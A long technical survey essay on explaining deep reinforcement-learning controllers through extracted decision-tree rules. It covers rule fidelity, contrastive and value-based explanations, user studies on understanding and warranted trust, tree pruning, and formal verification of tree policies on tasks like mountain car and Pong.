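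Engineers can test for causes by changing one input at a time. This follows the philosopher James Woodward's influential account, in which a factor explains an outcome if changing that factor alone would change the outcome. For the mountain car, they could hold the velocity at 0.005 and move the car from −0.5 to −0.3. If the network switches from "push right" to "push left" near −0.415, position affects the action as the rule implies. If it doesn't switch, the rule reflects some other pattern in the recorded runs.

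Engelhardt and colleagues ran a related test on a tree instead of its teacher. Their one-question tree for balancing a pole on a cart uses a weighted sum of four measurements. They changed one weight at a time and measured the return. The pole's angle mattered most, and the cart's velocity mattered so little that they could set its weight to zero. In many other trees, the input with the largest weight was not the most important. The test shows which inputs the tree's performance depends on, but the teacher may depend on others.

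The rule's conditions don't show its purpose. Pushing left moves the car away from the flag but gives it more speed for the next run-up. People usually want to know the purpose of an action. Yau and colleagues cite the psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that about 70 percent of everyday explanations refer to intentions. Even if a DQN has no intentions in the human sense, it picks actions by their expected reward, so a user can reasonably ask which future events that expectation is based on.

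### When the reader can supply the reason

Advocates of rules can reply that a short rule lets someone who knows the task work out the purpose. Engelhardt and colleagues provide a good example with a tree for swinging up a pendulum. The teacher was a network trained with TD3 rather than a DQN. Let θ be the pendulum's angle from upright and ω its angular velocity. Near the top, the tree's first question divides the states along the line

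ω = −5.3 sin θ

The minus sign means the pendulum is moving toward upright. The controller raises ω below this line and lowers ω above it, so the pendulum approaches the top along the line.

Engelhardt and colleagues compare this with the conservation of energy. To reach the top without further help, the pendulum needs as much kinetic energy as the rest of the climb will use up. For a rod of mass m and length ℓ that turns about one end, this means

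⅙ mℓ²ω² = ½ mgℓ (1 − cos θ)

The mass cancels, which leaves ω² = (3g/ℓ)(1 − cos θ). Since 1 − cos θ = 2 sin²(θ/2), the result for g = 10 and ℓ = 1 is

ω = −√60 sin(θ/2) ≈ −7.7 sin(θ/2)

The paper gives −5.5 sin(θ/2) because the calculation omits a factor of √2. The printed 5.5 can't be compared directly with the tree's 5.3, despite being close to it, because 5.5 multiplies sin(θ/2) and 5.3 multiplies sin θ, which is about twice as large near the top. The table gives the speeds toward upright in radians per second.

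| Angle from upright (radians) | Tree | Energy condition, corrected | Energy condition, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 1.57 | 1.16 | 0.82 |

The tree's speeds are therefore more than a third higher than the energy condition requires, so "come up fast, then brake" describes the rule better than "have just enough energy". A pendulum with exactly the required energy would coast upward ever more slowly and come to rest at the top. On the tree's line, it moves too fast to stop there unless the controller brakes. Near the top, gravity slows the pendulum at a rate of about 15θ, but staying on the line requires a deceleration of about 28θ (5.3² × θ), so the motor has to supply the difference.

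The example supports the reply, though it also shows that a person can recognize some physics in a short rule and still be partly wrong about the reason. But the rule is short enough for someone else to find the mistake, which would hardly be possible with the teacher's 734,806 weights.

Running the tree can also show what a question is for. Engelhardt and colleagues plotted how far the pendulum was from each question's dividing line during a run. For the question above, the distance fell to almost zero and stayed there, so they call it an equilibrium node. The distances for the two questions below it never settled. They call these questions swing-up nodes because they bring energy into the system. The mountain car's trees have only swing-up nodes, since the car does not have to balance anywhere.

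### When the reader can only guess

Readers can check their explanation of the pendulum's rule against physics. In the Wumpus World, they had no such standard for explaining why the baseline DQN kept pushing against walls it had just hit. Pawlicki and colleagues suspect that the penalties were responsible. The agent lost 5 points for hitting a wall and 1,000 for dying, so the network may have assigned a higher value to another bump than to turning toward a possible pit.

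This explanation is incomplete, because the controller could also avoid pits by turning on the spot forever. Each turn loses only 1 point, which is less than it loses by bumping into the wall. The habit could also come from badly estimated Q-values, or from the inputs, which include the controller's position but apparently not the direction it is facing.

The other two DQNs don't settle the question. The rules extracted from the explorative DQN, which had a wall penalty of 50, no longer included bumps, but several of its other rewards also differed. The memory DQN had the same rewards, yet its rules again included moving forward after a bump, though this covered only about 900 of 200,000 recorded cases. Retraining the baseline network with only one penalty changed would be a better test.

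A program can present a rule as the answer to a "why" question without giving a reason for the action. *Why?*, by Mishra, Soni and colleagues, presents PolicyExplainer, which answers "why", "why not" and "when" questions with rules from a decision tree. The tree matches the policy in at least 99 percent of states. In one demonstration, a robot can carry two boxes, but its designers trained it to carry only one at a time. A user who doesn't know this asks why it moved east instead of picking up a second box. The program finds the most similar state in which the robot would pick up a box and displays the rules for both states. They show that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing.

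Mishra and colleagues conclude that the user now understands why the robot left the box behind, but the rules describe only the robot's habit, not the training that caused it. The rewards would not explain the habit either, since carrying both boxes together would earn the same rewards in fewer steps.

Practitioners have noticed this problem. For *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten people who regularly use explanation tools for reinforcement learning. One complained that the explanations just repeated what the system had done in the last few steps. Another used decision trees to explain a game controller and often got answers such as "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B". The explanations for more sophisticated moves were obviously wrong.

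A third practitioner doubted his tool's explanation that a self-driving car had accelerated because a traffic light was about to turn green and might not stay green for long. He thought the policy was incapable of such reasoning and that the car had probably just been going downhill. The tool had learned from explanations written by human observers. People who supply their own reasons for an extracted rule can make the same mistake of crediting the network with their understanding of the task.

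Wu and colleagues built a tool that looks for causes in the network itself by hiding one object at a time and measuring how much the action probabilities change. This directly tests each object's influence, although a picture with an object missing may be unlike anything in the network's training.

### Rules that keep the values

Rules can convey part of the purpose if they include Q-values as well as actions. The rule ensembles whose weights add up to Q-values do this without a teacher. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, extract the values from a trained DQN. They build a separate tree for each action, and each leaf has a linear formula that estimates the action's Q-value. (*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar method, the Q-BSP forest, which also has one tree per action.)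 The training works as follows:

1. Let the trained DQN perform the task, with many random actions at first and fewer later, and record the Q-values.
2. Send each record to its leaf and adjust the leaf's formula by gradient descent.
3. If a formula stops improving enough, split its leaf with the question that leaves the least variation in Q-values on each side.

In one group of mountain car states, the car is on the left and has almost stopped, and pushing right has the highest average value, −29.4. In another, the car is climbing the left-hand hill faster, and pushing left has the highest average value, −25.2. Liu and colleagues explain that the second car is storing energy for its final run. The values show only that it is closer to finishing, so the reader has to use physics to work out why pushing left helps.

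These trees are large and imperfect. On the mountain car task, they needed 453 leaves and had a return of −149.9, compared with −126.4 for the DQN. Another type of tree estimated the Q-values more accurately but had a return of only −178.7. Liu and colleagues attribute this lower return to the tree's training data, which gave the DQN's poor early experience as much weight as its later play.

This example shows what the Q-values add. Two cars are at position 0.2 on the right-hand slope, both rolling right faster than 0.0132. Both fall under the same rule in the six-rule tree, which is to push right. The step counts below follow from the task's equations and assume good play after the first push. The Q-values use γ = 0.99.

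| | Slow car (velocity 0.0165) | Fast car (velocity 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Action rule | Push right | Push right |
| Steps to the flag after pushing right | 34 | 7 |
| Steps to the flag after one push left | About 85 | 7 |
| Q-value of pushing right | −28.9 | −6.8 |
| Q-value of pushing left | About −57 | −6.8 |

One wrong push delays the slow car by about 50 steps but doesn't delay the fast car. The action rule does not distinguish between the two situations, while a rule with accurate values would show a user in which one the choice matters. Neither rule explains the delay, which occurs because the slow car, after a push to the left, stops short of the flag, rolls back and has to swing up the left-hand hill again.

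### Why one action rather than another

The difference between two Q-values fits the way people often ask for reasons. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a "why" question contains an implicit contrast. "Why did the car push right?" may mean "rather than left" or "rather than wait". A contrastive explanation answers one of these questions. For example, the car pushed right rather than left because pushing left would add about 50 steps.

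More detailed methods break the difference between two actions' Q-values into parts. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) separates the expected reward by when it will arrive. In its comparison of firing and doing nothing in the Atari game Seaquest, firing brings a reward sooner and doing nothing brings it later, after which the two expectations converge. The choice affects only the timing of the reward, which a single pair of Q-values would not show.

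In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed a method that separates the expected reward by type. In the Wumpus World, it could track the expected penalty for hitting walls separately from the expected penalty for dying. If the baseline DQN pushed against walls to avoid pits, turning should have a worse expected death penalty than pushing against the wall.

Yau and colleagues record the expected future states themselves. While the DQN learns its Q-values, their method also learns a belief map H, which estimates how often each state-action pair will occur later, with distant visits counting less. The update follows the same pattern as Q-learning:

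H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (1ₛₐ + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a))

Here α is the size of the adjustment, 1ₛₐ adds one visit to the current pair, and a′ is the best action in the next state. If both maps are tables that start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value. This is not guaranteed for deep networks, which start from random weights, but the method still gave useful results with them.

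In the mountain car, every step gives a reward of −1, so the slow car's Q-value of −28.9 would correspond to 28.9 discounted visits, all on the right-hand slope. After a push to the left, the map would show about 57 discounted visits, spread over the valley and both slopes. Comparing the maps would show the extra swing, which is not visible in the Q-values.

Explanations can also contrast whole policies. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) compares the expected outcomes of the learned policy with those of an alternative. Participants in its study preferred explanations of the overall strategy to explanations of single actions, perhaps because the best single action was usually obvious. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) uses "contrastive" to mean describing a new policy by its exceptions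 to a familiar one. An example is "Push in the direction of motion, except when starting up the right-hand slope too slowly", which is short but gives only the conditions for each action, not the reasons.

### Turning a policy into text

Putting rules into sentences does not add reasons either, though it makes them easier to consult. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, developed a system that answers questions such as "When will you tilt the antenna up?" It works in five steps:

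1. Record 10,000 steps of a trained DQN in a database.
2. Have a language model translate the user's question into a database query.
3. Convert each measurement in the matching states into a level, such as low, medium or high.
4. Group similar states into clusters, and keep the conditions that the most common states in each cluster share.
5. Insert these conditions into a fixed sentence template.

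The language model does not write the explanation, because the models that Terra and colleagues tried for this left out information and made mistakes.

Terra and colleagues test the text by turning it back into rules. Each condition that holds adds to an action's score in proportion to how often the network took that action under that condition, and the action with the highest total is chosen. If no condition holds, the closest one is used. They then measure how well the rules predict the recorded actions and perform the task.

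The system is meant to improve on Autonomous Policy Explanation (APE), which Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah published in 2017. APE allows only two levels per measurement, and its computing time can grow exponentially with the number of measurements. It cannot give a condition for an action that occurs with every combination of levels, and it can give the same condition for different actions. The table compares the methods using two levels per measurement, with results averaged over several settings. The antenna task is to adjust the tilt of mobile phone antennas, and the F1 score measures agreement with the network on a scale from 0 to 100.

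| Task | Conditions, APE | Conditions, new method | F1, APE | F1, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | No explanation | 13.6 | – | 72.3 |
| Mountain car | No explanation | 7.6 | – | 54.0 |
| Lunar lander | 56.9 | 24.4 | 35.1 | 28.9 |
| Antenna tilt | 16.8 | 17.9 | 60.2 | 52.4 |

The new method always produces an explanation, but APE's explanations match the network better where both methods work. More levels help; with five levels and adjusted thresholds, the F1 score for the mountain car rose to 88.9, and runs controlled by the rules averaged about 127 steps, where 200 means failure. These F1 scores may be too high, because the explanations were tested on the same records used to write them. The rules failed at pole balancing and landing, which Terra and colleagues attribute to mistakes in a few critical states.

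In the antenna task, the rules that matched the network's actions most often (80 percent of the time) earned 0.505 points per step. Rules that matched only 70 percent of the time earned 0.544, close to the network's 0.554.

The text lists the conditions under which an action was chosen and how often they occurred, which shows when it was chosen but not why. The antenna network could support a fuller explanation because it was trained with separate rewards for signal coverage and signal quality. An operator could then learn, for example, that tilting the antenna up is better than tilting it down because the gain in coverage outweighs the loss in quality. Terra and colleagues leave such contrastive explanations to future work.

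## Do people understand the rules, and trust the system when they should?

The case for giving users rules depends on two assumptions, that people can understand the rules and that this understanding helps them rely on the system when it is right. Experiments partly support the first, at least for small trees. The second is harder to defend, because in several studies explanations made people more trusting but no better at spotting bad advice.

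### What to measure

Understanding, felt trust and warranted trust can change independently. To measure understanding, researchers usually show participants a situation and ask which action the controller will take. They measure felt trust with questionnaires, typically on a scale from 1 to 5. Warranted trust means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Researchers can measure it only by observing how people respond to good and bad advice, so they need to know which advice is bad.

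Suppose a system suggests one of two actions in each of 100 cases, and 80 of its suggestions are right. A user who rejects a suggestion takes the other action.

| User | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Persuaded | 76 | 19 | 77 |
| Discerning | 72 | 4 | 88 |

If an explanation turned the skeptical user into the persuaded one, trust ratings and the number of correct decisions would probably both rise. But the persuaded user accepts 95 percent of both the right and the wrong advice, so the explanation has not helped this user tell them apart. Decisions improve only because the system is usually right. Researchers therefore need to report how often users accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, not just how many decisions are correct.

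### Tracing a small tree

Silva and colleagues asked 15 people to work out by hand what each of three pole-balancing controllers would do in five states. The controllers were a decision tree, a decision list (in which a "yes" to any question leads straight to an action), and a simplified neural network. After working through each one, participants rated how readable it was and how useful it would be as a decision aid.

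The participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished sooner with them. Both effects were large. The published test statistics imply that the type of controller accounted for about 58 percent of the variation in ratings, excluding differences between participants, and that Kendall's W for completion times was 0.87, where 1 means that the order of the controllers from fastest to slowest was the same for every participant.

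However, these results mainly concern how tedious the calculation is. Silva and colleagues had simplified the network to spare the participants, who said after seeing the full version that they would have given up on it. Nobody explains a network by asking users to multiply out its weights, so a comparison with a saliency map or with no explanation would have been more informative. The analysis covered ratings and times, but not the share of correct predictions. Participants also rated the controllers as decision aids without using them to make any decisions. Silva and colleagues trained the tree and the list directly with PPO, so the study did not test extracted rules.

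### Tracing rules about nameless features

The 2025 SILVER study did test extracted rules. The original SILVER method comes from Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*. They argue that local explanations such as SHAP can build trust but don't let users predict what a controller will do elsewhere. SILVER therefore uses SHAP's results to build a global description:

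1. Calculate how much each measurement contributed to the controller's choice in every recorded state.
2. Group states with similar contributions into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, look for states that lie about equally far from both centers.
4. Fit a linear formula to these boundary states.

For a DQN that balances a pole on a cart, the result is a single boundary between pushing left and pushing right:

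0.5x + 0.687ẋ + 1.09θ + θ̇ + 0.018 = 0

Here x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle, and the dots mark their rates of change.

Qian and Zhao extended the method to games with more actions and tested one of the resulting decision trees on 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. The tree imitated a PPO network that played Ms. Pac-Man. Participants received the tree and four game states, worked out which action the tree would take in each state, and rated how much they trusted the tree. Qian and colleagues describe a study with the same design and 50 participants.

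The tree's questions have no everyday meaning. Its inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and the first question is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Qian and colleagues used a language model to put a path from their newer tree into words. According to the text, the controller took action 7 because feature 13 exceeded its threshold while features 7 and 11 stayed below theirs. A participant could trace this path without learning whether a ghost was nearby. To apply the tree to a new screen, a user would also need the network that computes the features.

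The same paper includes a lunar lander tree with named measurements, which is much easier to understand. One of its paths reduces to firing the main engine if the lander is descending faster than 0.1 and its rotation speed is at most 0.02. But the participants saw only the Ms. Pac-Man tree.

The 50 participants may not have seen the tree printed in the newer paper, either. That tree starts with feature 13, but the four published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12. Those values fit the 2025 tree, so the participants probably worked with that one, which Qian and Zhao had fitted to only 36 states.

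Both studies asked participants to predict the tree's action rather than the network's. If people trace a tree correctly 90 percent of the time and the tree matches the network 80 percent of the time, they will predict the network's action correctly about 72 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8), plus any cases where a misreading of the tree happens to match the network. Even when the rules are clear, the tree's fidelity limits how much a reader can learn about the network.

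The trust ratings are also hard to interpret. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method enhances trust, but they describe no group that rated the system without the tree. They planned a "trust calibration task", in which participants watch clips of the network and the tree playing and rate their trust in each. This compares how much participants trust the two players, but to measure calibration, the researchers would have to check whether participants trusted good moves more than bad ones.

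*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* comes closer to how people might encounter extracted rules in practice. It uses decision trees as an intermediate step in producing a text about agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Participants judged whether the text was reasonable and helpful, and then chose the agent's next move "according to the explanation". With this wording, a participant could answer correctly and still be wrong about the agent if the explanation was inaccurate.

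### More trust in a brittle player

The best-known evidence that explanations raise trust in a DQN comes from a study of a dashboard rather than extracted rules. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested the dashboard for a network that played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player collects points along the lines of a board while avoiding enemies. The dashboard plotted how far the network's value estimates were from the rewards it later collected, and how much the current state differed from the nearest training example. It also included a short text and forecasts of how the network would perform if the board changed.

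Eighteen people watched three versions of the player, some with the dashboard and some without. Average trust was 3.32 out of 5 with the dashboard and 2.6 without it. The abstract calls this increase statistically significant, but the results section reports p = .058 and calls it not significant. That p-value corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .12.

Acceptance scores rose significantly, from 2.67 to 4.02. The acceptance questions measured whether people found the interface useful, not whether they would rely on the player. People with the dashboard also had about 15 minutes of training, while the others had less than five. The dashboard group predicted the network's performance only slightly better than the others did.

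More trust may not have been the right outcome. The network played significantly worse when the researchers removed a single enemy, which suggested that it used the enemies as cues instead of learning a robust strategy. A well-informed viewer would trust it on the familiar board but not on altered ones. An average trust score can't show whether viewers made this distinction, and a rise might mean that a professional-looking display had reassured them about a brittle player.

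Other researchers have used questions that reveal more about understanding. In *xSRL* (2024), a study with 270 participants, people had to say whether an agent had acted to reach its goal, avoid a risky area or respond to an attack. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomized study with 70 participants, which tested whether explanations help non-experts find the cause of an agent's failure. One hypothesis was that explanations would also increase trust, but someone who learns why a controller fails may have good reason to trust it less.

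Researchers can also ask people in questionnaires how well they understand a system, but the answers are no substitute for a test. *CausalXRL* (2026) explains agents with small diagrams of causes and effects. Participants rated their agreement that they could anticipate the agents' next moves at 4.00 on average, the lowest of six ratings. The highest, 4.75, was for the explanations being consistent with the agents' strategies, which people can hardly judge unless they know those strategies from another source.

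### When explanations make mistakes harder to catch

Studies of decision aids outside reinforcement learning have measured more directly whether people trust a model when they should. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports preregistered, randomized experiments with 3,800 participants. The main task was to estimate apartment prices with help from a linear formula. The formula used either few or many inputs, and participants saw either the formula itself or only its output. All versions gave the same output, so any difference in people's decisions came from the presentation.

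People who saw a formula with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following the model when that would have helped them. Seeing the formula also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, probably because of information overload. If-then rules might overload people less than a formula does, but researchers still can't treat a successful tracing test of the rules as evidence that people will make better decisions.

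Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Like the persuaded user in the table, participants were more likely to accept the system's answer when it came with an explanation, whether or not the answer was correct.

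In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary explanations with designs that make people think first, for example by having them decide before they see the advice. They report that these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but that participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A developer who chose a design by user ratings would therefore have rejected the ones that best reduced this reliance.

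Explanations do not always have this effect. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with a simulated AI system. When a maze was difficult and the explanation made the suggested route easy to check, they accepted fewer wrong answers.

This result suggests a limit on what extracted rules can do. A doctor can easily check whether a patient's lactate is above 4 and blood pressure below 65, but this confirms only that the rule applies, not that a high dose of fluid will help. In a maze, by contrast, following the suggested route shows whether it leads to the exit. Rules should therefore be most useful to people who know the task well enough to notice a missing or unreasonable condition, such as a doctor who notices that a rule ignores heart failure.

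Showing people well-chosen examples of an agent's behavior may work better than showing them rules for some purposes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) asked participants whether a change to an agent had improved it. Demonstrations that highlighted differences between the old and new policies helped them judge this, especially when the change had made the agent worse. Their trust also matched the agent's quality more closely. This is evidence for the last step of the argument, that explanations can lead to warranted trust, but the explanations in this study were examples instead of rules.

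### Readable paths, unreadable trees

People can follow a single decision in a very large tree because each answer rules out a whole branch. In a balanced tree, doubling the number of leaves adds only one question to each path, so reaching an action in a tree with 4,096 leaves takes 12 of its 4,095 questions. At five seconds per question, a person could follow one path in a minute, but reading the whole tree would take nearly six hours.

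Long paths can also be simpler than they look. The mountain car has only two inputs, position and velocity, so a path with 15 questions reduces to at most a lower and an upper limit for each, or four numbers. Even in a tree with 340 leaves, each leaf is then a short rule. With 50 inputs, however, the 15 questions could concern 15 different measurements.

Questions about the whole policy are harder to answer. To find out whether the car ever pushes left while rolling quickly to the right, a reader may have to check a large share of the leaves. A person cannot hold hundreds of rules in mind to see the overall strategy. If people can read a tree only one path at a time, it works as a local explanation and loses much of its advantage over saliency maps and SHAP. A program can search all the leaves, but the reader has to know what to look for.

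The two readability measures that Kohler and colleagues use reflect this distinction. Computing time represents the effort of following one decision, and program size represents the effort of reading the whole policy. One of their examples is a linear policy for the mountain car, which calculates three scores from position x and velocity v:

| Action | Formula | Score at x = −0.5 and v = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
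| Push left | 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575 | −0.218 |
| Do nothing | −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630 | −0.302 |
| Push right | −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054 | 0.518 |

The car pushes right. Reaching this answer takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons. The six-rule tree that Engelhardt and colleagues extracted needs at most three comparisons.

Trees were more readable than neural networks when readability was measured by computing time, but small networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when it was measured by program size. The number of measurements in the state was the most important predictor of both scores, especially computing time. If a task has 180 inputs, simplifying the state description may therefore help readers more than switching to another kind of surrogate.

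Kohler and colleagues validate these measures by showing that they lead to conclusions similar to those of older user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models with equations. This supports the ranking of broad types of model, but the measures don't account for what a rule means to a reader. A computer checks "feature 13 is at most 0.81" as quickly as "velocity is at most 0", but a reader can connect only the second to what the car is doing.

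The tracing experiments also don't show how many rules people can handle, because neither Silva and colleagues nor Qian and Zhao compared trees of different sizes. Any fixed limit, such as ten or twenty rules, would be a guess, and the actual limit probably depends on how familiar the conditions are.

### Pruning

If a tree is too large, engineers can prune it after extraction. Ringer and Tokic compared two standard methods with one that also considers how the controller uses the tree. The standard methods either limit the depth or cut branches in which one action already dominates. The new method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), works as follows:

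1. Run the tree on the task and count how often the controller visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree, and keep the change if the return is still high enough.
4. If it is too low, split the batch in half and test each half separately.
5. Merge neighboring leaves that name the same action, then repeat.

The minimum return for each new tree depends on the return of the last accepted tree. Suppose the original tree has a return of 200, each step may lower the return by up to 10, and the return may never fall below 140. If the last accepted tree had a return of 185, the next must have at least 175. Small losses can add up until the return reaches 140.

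DACP did better than the standard methods on most tasks. The table shows selected steps for a lunar lander with continuously adjustable engines, for which the usual target return is 200. The teacher was not a DQN.

| Leaves | Return | Percentage of the teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4 |

A tree with 32 leaves still meets the target, at about one thirtieth of the original size. But the return does not fall steadily as the tree shrinks, and the tree with 126 leaves does worse than the one with 32. Returns vary widely, by about 90 to 150 points on either side of the average, so some of the differences may be chance. An engineer who picks the best-looking tree should test it again on new runs.

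Like any selection by return, this kind of pruning is better suited to rules that will replace the network than to rules meant to explain it. It is risky even for replacement, because the rarely visited nodes it removes might be the ones that handle emergencies. If an emergency doesn't occur in the test runs, removing the response to it won't lower the return.

Ringer and Tokic measure a tree's readability by its number of leaves and acknowledge that user studies are still needed. They note that people may find a larger tree with clearer conditions easier to read than a smaller one.

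### An experiment with a DQN adviser

The SILVER studies used rules extracted from a reinforcement-learning controller, but tested only whether people could work out what a printed tree would do. They did not test whether people could then predict what the network would do, or whether they made better use of its advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments measured how people used a model, but that model was a formula for prices, not a reinforcement-learning controller. An experiment that tests whether people can read the rules, predict the network and use its advice well would need a task in which the researchers can tell good advice from bad.

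The lunar lander would be suitable because its measurements have names and a simulator can show what happens after each action. The researchers would train a DQN in calm air and then have it advise people landing in a side wind. Some of its advice would be bad, and a careful reader could discover why, because the wind is visible on the screen but no rule mentions it. Participants would practice landing first so that they could recognize bad advice.

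The researchers would assign participants at random to five groups.

| Group | Shown with each suggestion |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | The extracted rule that applies |
| 3 | The rule that applies and the full list of about ten rules |
| 4 | The same as group 3, but with a list of about 100 rules |
| 5 | A plausible rule of the same length that does not come from the network |

The two lists should have the same fidelity, so that any difference between groups 3 and 4 reflects length, not accuracy. Group 5 tests whether a made-up rule changes people's decisions as much as a real one. If it does, people are being persuaded by the presence of a reason rather than by information about the network.

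The game would pause at selected moments. Participants would choose an action, see the DQN's suggestion, and then make a final choice. Comparing the two choices would show whether the advice changed their minds, although asking for a first choice may itself reduce overreliance. Afterwards they would predict the network's action in new states, without seeing its suggestion, and rate their trust. The record-keeping could follow *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), a study of a game with AI advisers that logged each suggestion, the participant's action, the time and the final score, and collected trust ratings separately.

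The experiment would need far more people than the studies of trees did. It would take about 385 independent decisions per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 50 to 40 percent in how often people accept bad advice, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If each participant received ten bad suggestions, and decisions by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the experiment would need about 108 participants per group, or 540 in total.

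Rules would improve warranted trust if groups 2 and 3 rejected more bad advice than group 1 and accepted at least as much good advice. If these groups predicted the network's behavior better but accepted just as much bad advice, they would understand it better without making better decisions, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh found. If they accepted more advice of both kinds, the rules would have increased their trust without helping them tell good advice from bad.

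## Can the rules be used to check and correct the controller?

Extracted rules are readable, and a computer can also check them. If the rules run in place of the network, engineers can sometimes prove that the controller will never do certain things. If the network stays in control, they can use the rules to find its weaknesses or block some of its actions.

### Why a tree is easier to check than a network

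A decision tree divides the possible states into regions and assigns one action to each. If every question compares one measurement with a threshold, each region is a box that a few inequalities can describe. Suppose engineers want to prove that the six-rule mountain car tree never pushes left while the car is rolling right faster than 0.0132. Three of its rules push left, and they require velocities of at most −0.0136, −0.00002 and 0.0132. A velocity above 0.0132 meets none of these conditions, so the property holds in every possible state, including those no test reached.

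A network also divides the states into regions, but far more of them. A typical hidden unit outputs either a weighted sum or zero, so two layers of 64 units allow up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of active and inactive units. Verification programs can rule out most of these without examining each one, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), programs that check a network's single decisions are mature, but checks over many steps are still hard to scale.

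Trees are also hard to check over many steps, because each action leads to new states that may fall into different regions. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues prove in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that no algorithm can decide for every tree-controlled system whether it will ever reach an unsafe state. The question becomes decidable with a time limit, but it belongs to a class of problems at least as hard as the NP-hard question about networks. Practical cases are often easier, because most sets of states stay within a single branch at each step.

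### Proving that a Pong player never loses

Bastani and colleagues attempted such proofs for trees extracted with VIPER. They had no equations for the Atari game Pong, so they built a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of a screen 30 units wide and 20 units high. The ball bounces off the walls and the paddle without losing speed, and the player loses if the paddle misses it. They extracted the tree from a network trained by adjusting its policy directly, not from a DQN. The tree had 31 nodes (15 questions and 16 leaves) and played perfectly in tests.

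A solver can't go through an endless game step by step, so the proof uses induction:

1. The ball starts in the top half of the screen, the safe region.
2. From any state in this region, the ball returns to it within 40 steps.
3. Once the ball is back, the second step applies again, so the player never loses.

The limit is 40 because the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to cover the height of the screen twice.

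To prove the second step, Bastani and colleagues used Z3, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of logical conditions. They gave it the opposite claim, that a ball can start in the safe region, move for 40 steps according to the physics and the tree's choices, and never return. If no numbers satisfy these conditions, the player is safe. Any solution describes a game that the player loses.

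Z3 found a game that the player could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues tried two separate repairs. In one, they added a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action in the region where the tree had chosen badly. In the other, they lengthened the paddle from 8 to 9 units. Z3 proved that the player never loses with either repair, and each check took less than five seconds.

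Only the new question corrects the controller. The longer paddle compensates for the controller's flaw by making the task easier.

### Robustness and stability

Some properties, such as robustness, can be checked without equations of motion. A controller is robust in a given state if small changes to the measurements don't change its action. The six-rule tree pushes the car right at position −0.5 with velocity 0.01. In the nearest states with a different action, the car is rolling left, so errors of less than 0.01 in both measurements cannot change the action. For any tree, a program can find this margin by computing the distance from the state to each region with a different action.

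The table lists what Bastani and colleagues checked. Only the tree for Atari Pong came from a DQN.

| Task and property | Size of the tree | Teacher | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong: never loses | 31 nodes | Policy network | Under 5 s |
| Atari Pong: robustness in one state | 769 nodes | DQN | Under 2.9 s |
| Pole balancing: pole stays up for 10 steps | 3 nodes | Policy network | 1.5 s |
| Pole balancing: stability | 3 nodes, with a formula in each leaf | Controller computed from the physics | 3.9 s |

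Bastani and colleagues measured the tree's robustness in five states of Atari Pong and found distances between 0.5 and 2.8. Reluplex, a program that verifies networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Checking the tree was much faster, but Reluplex was not run on the DQN from which the tree was extracted. That DQN used screen images, so they ran Reluplex on another network that took the tree's seven measurements as inputs. Reluplex also dates from 2017, and newer programs use tighter approximations.

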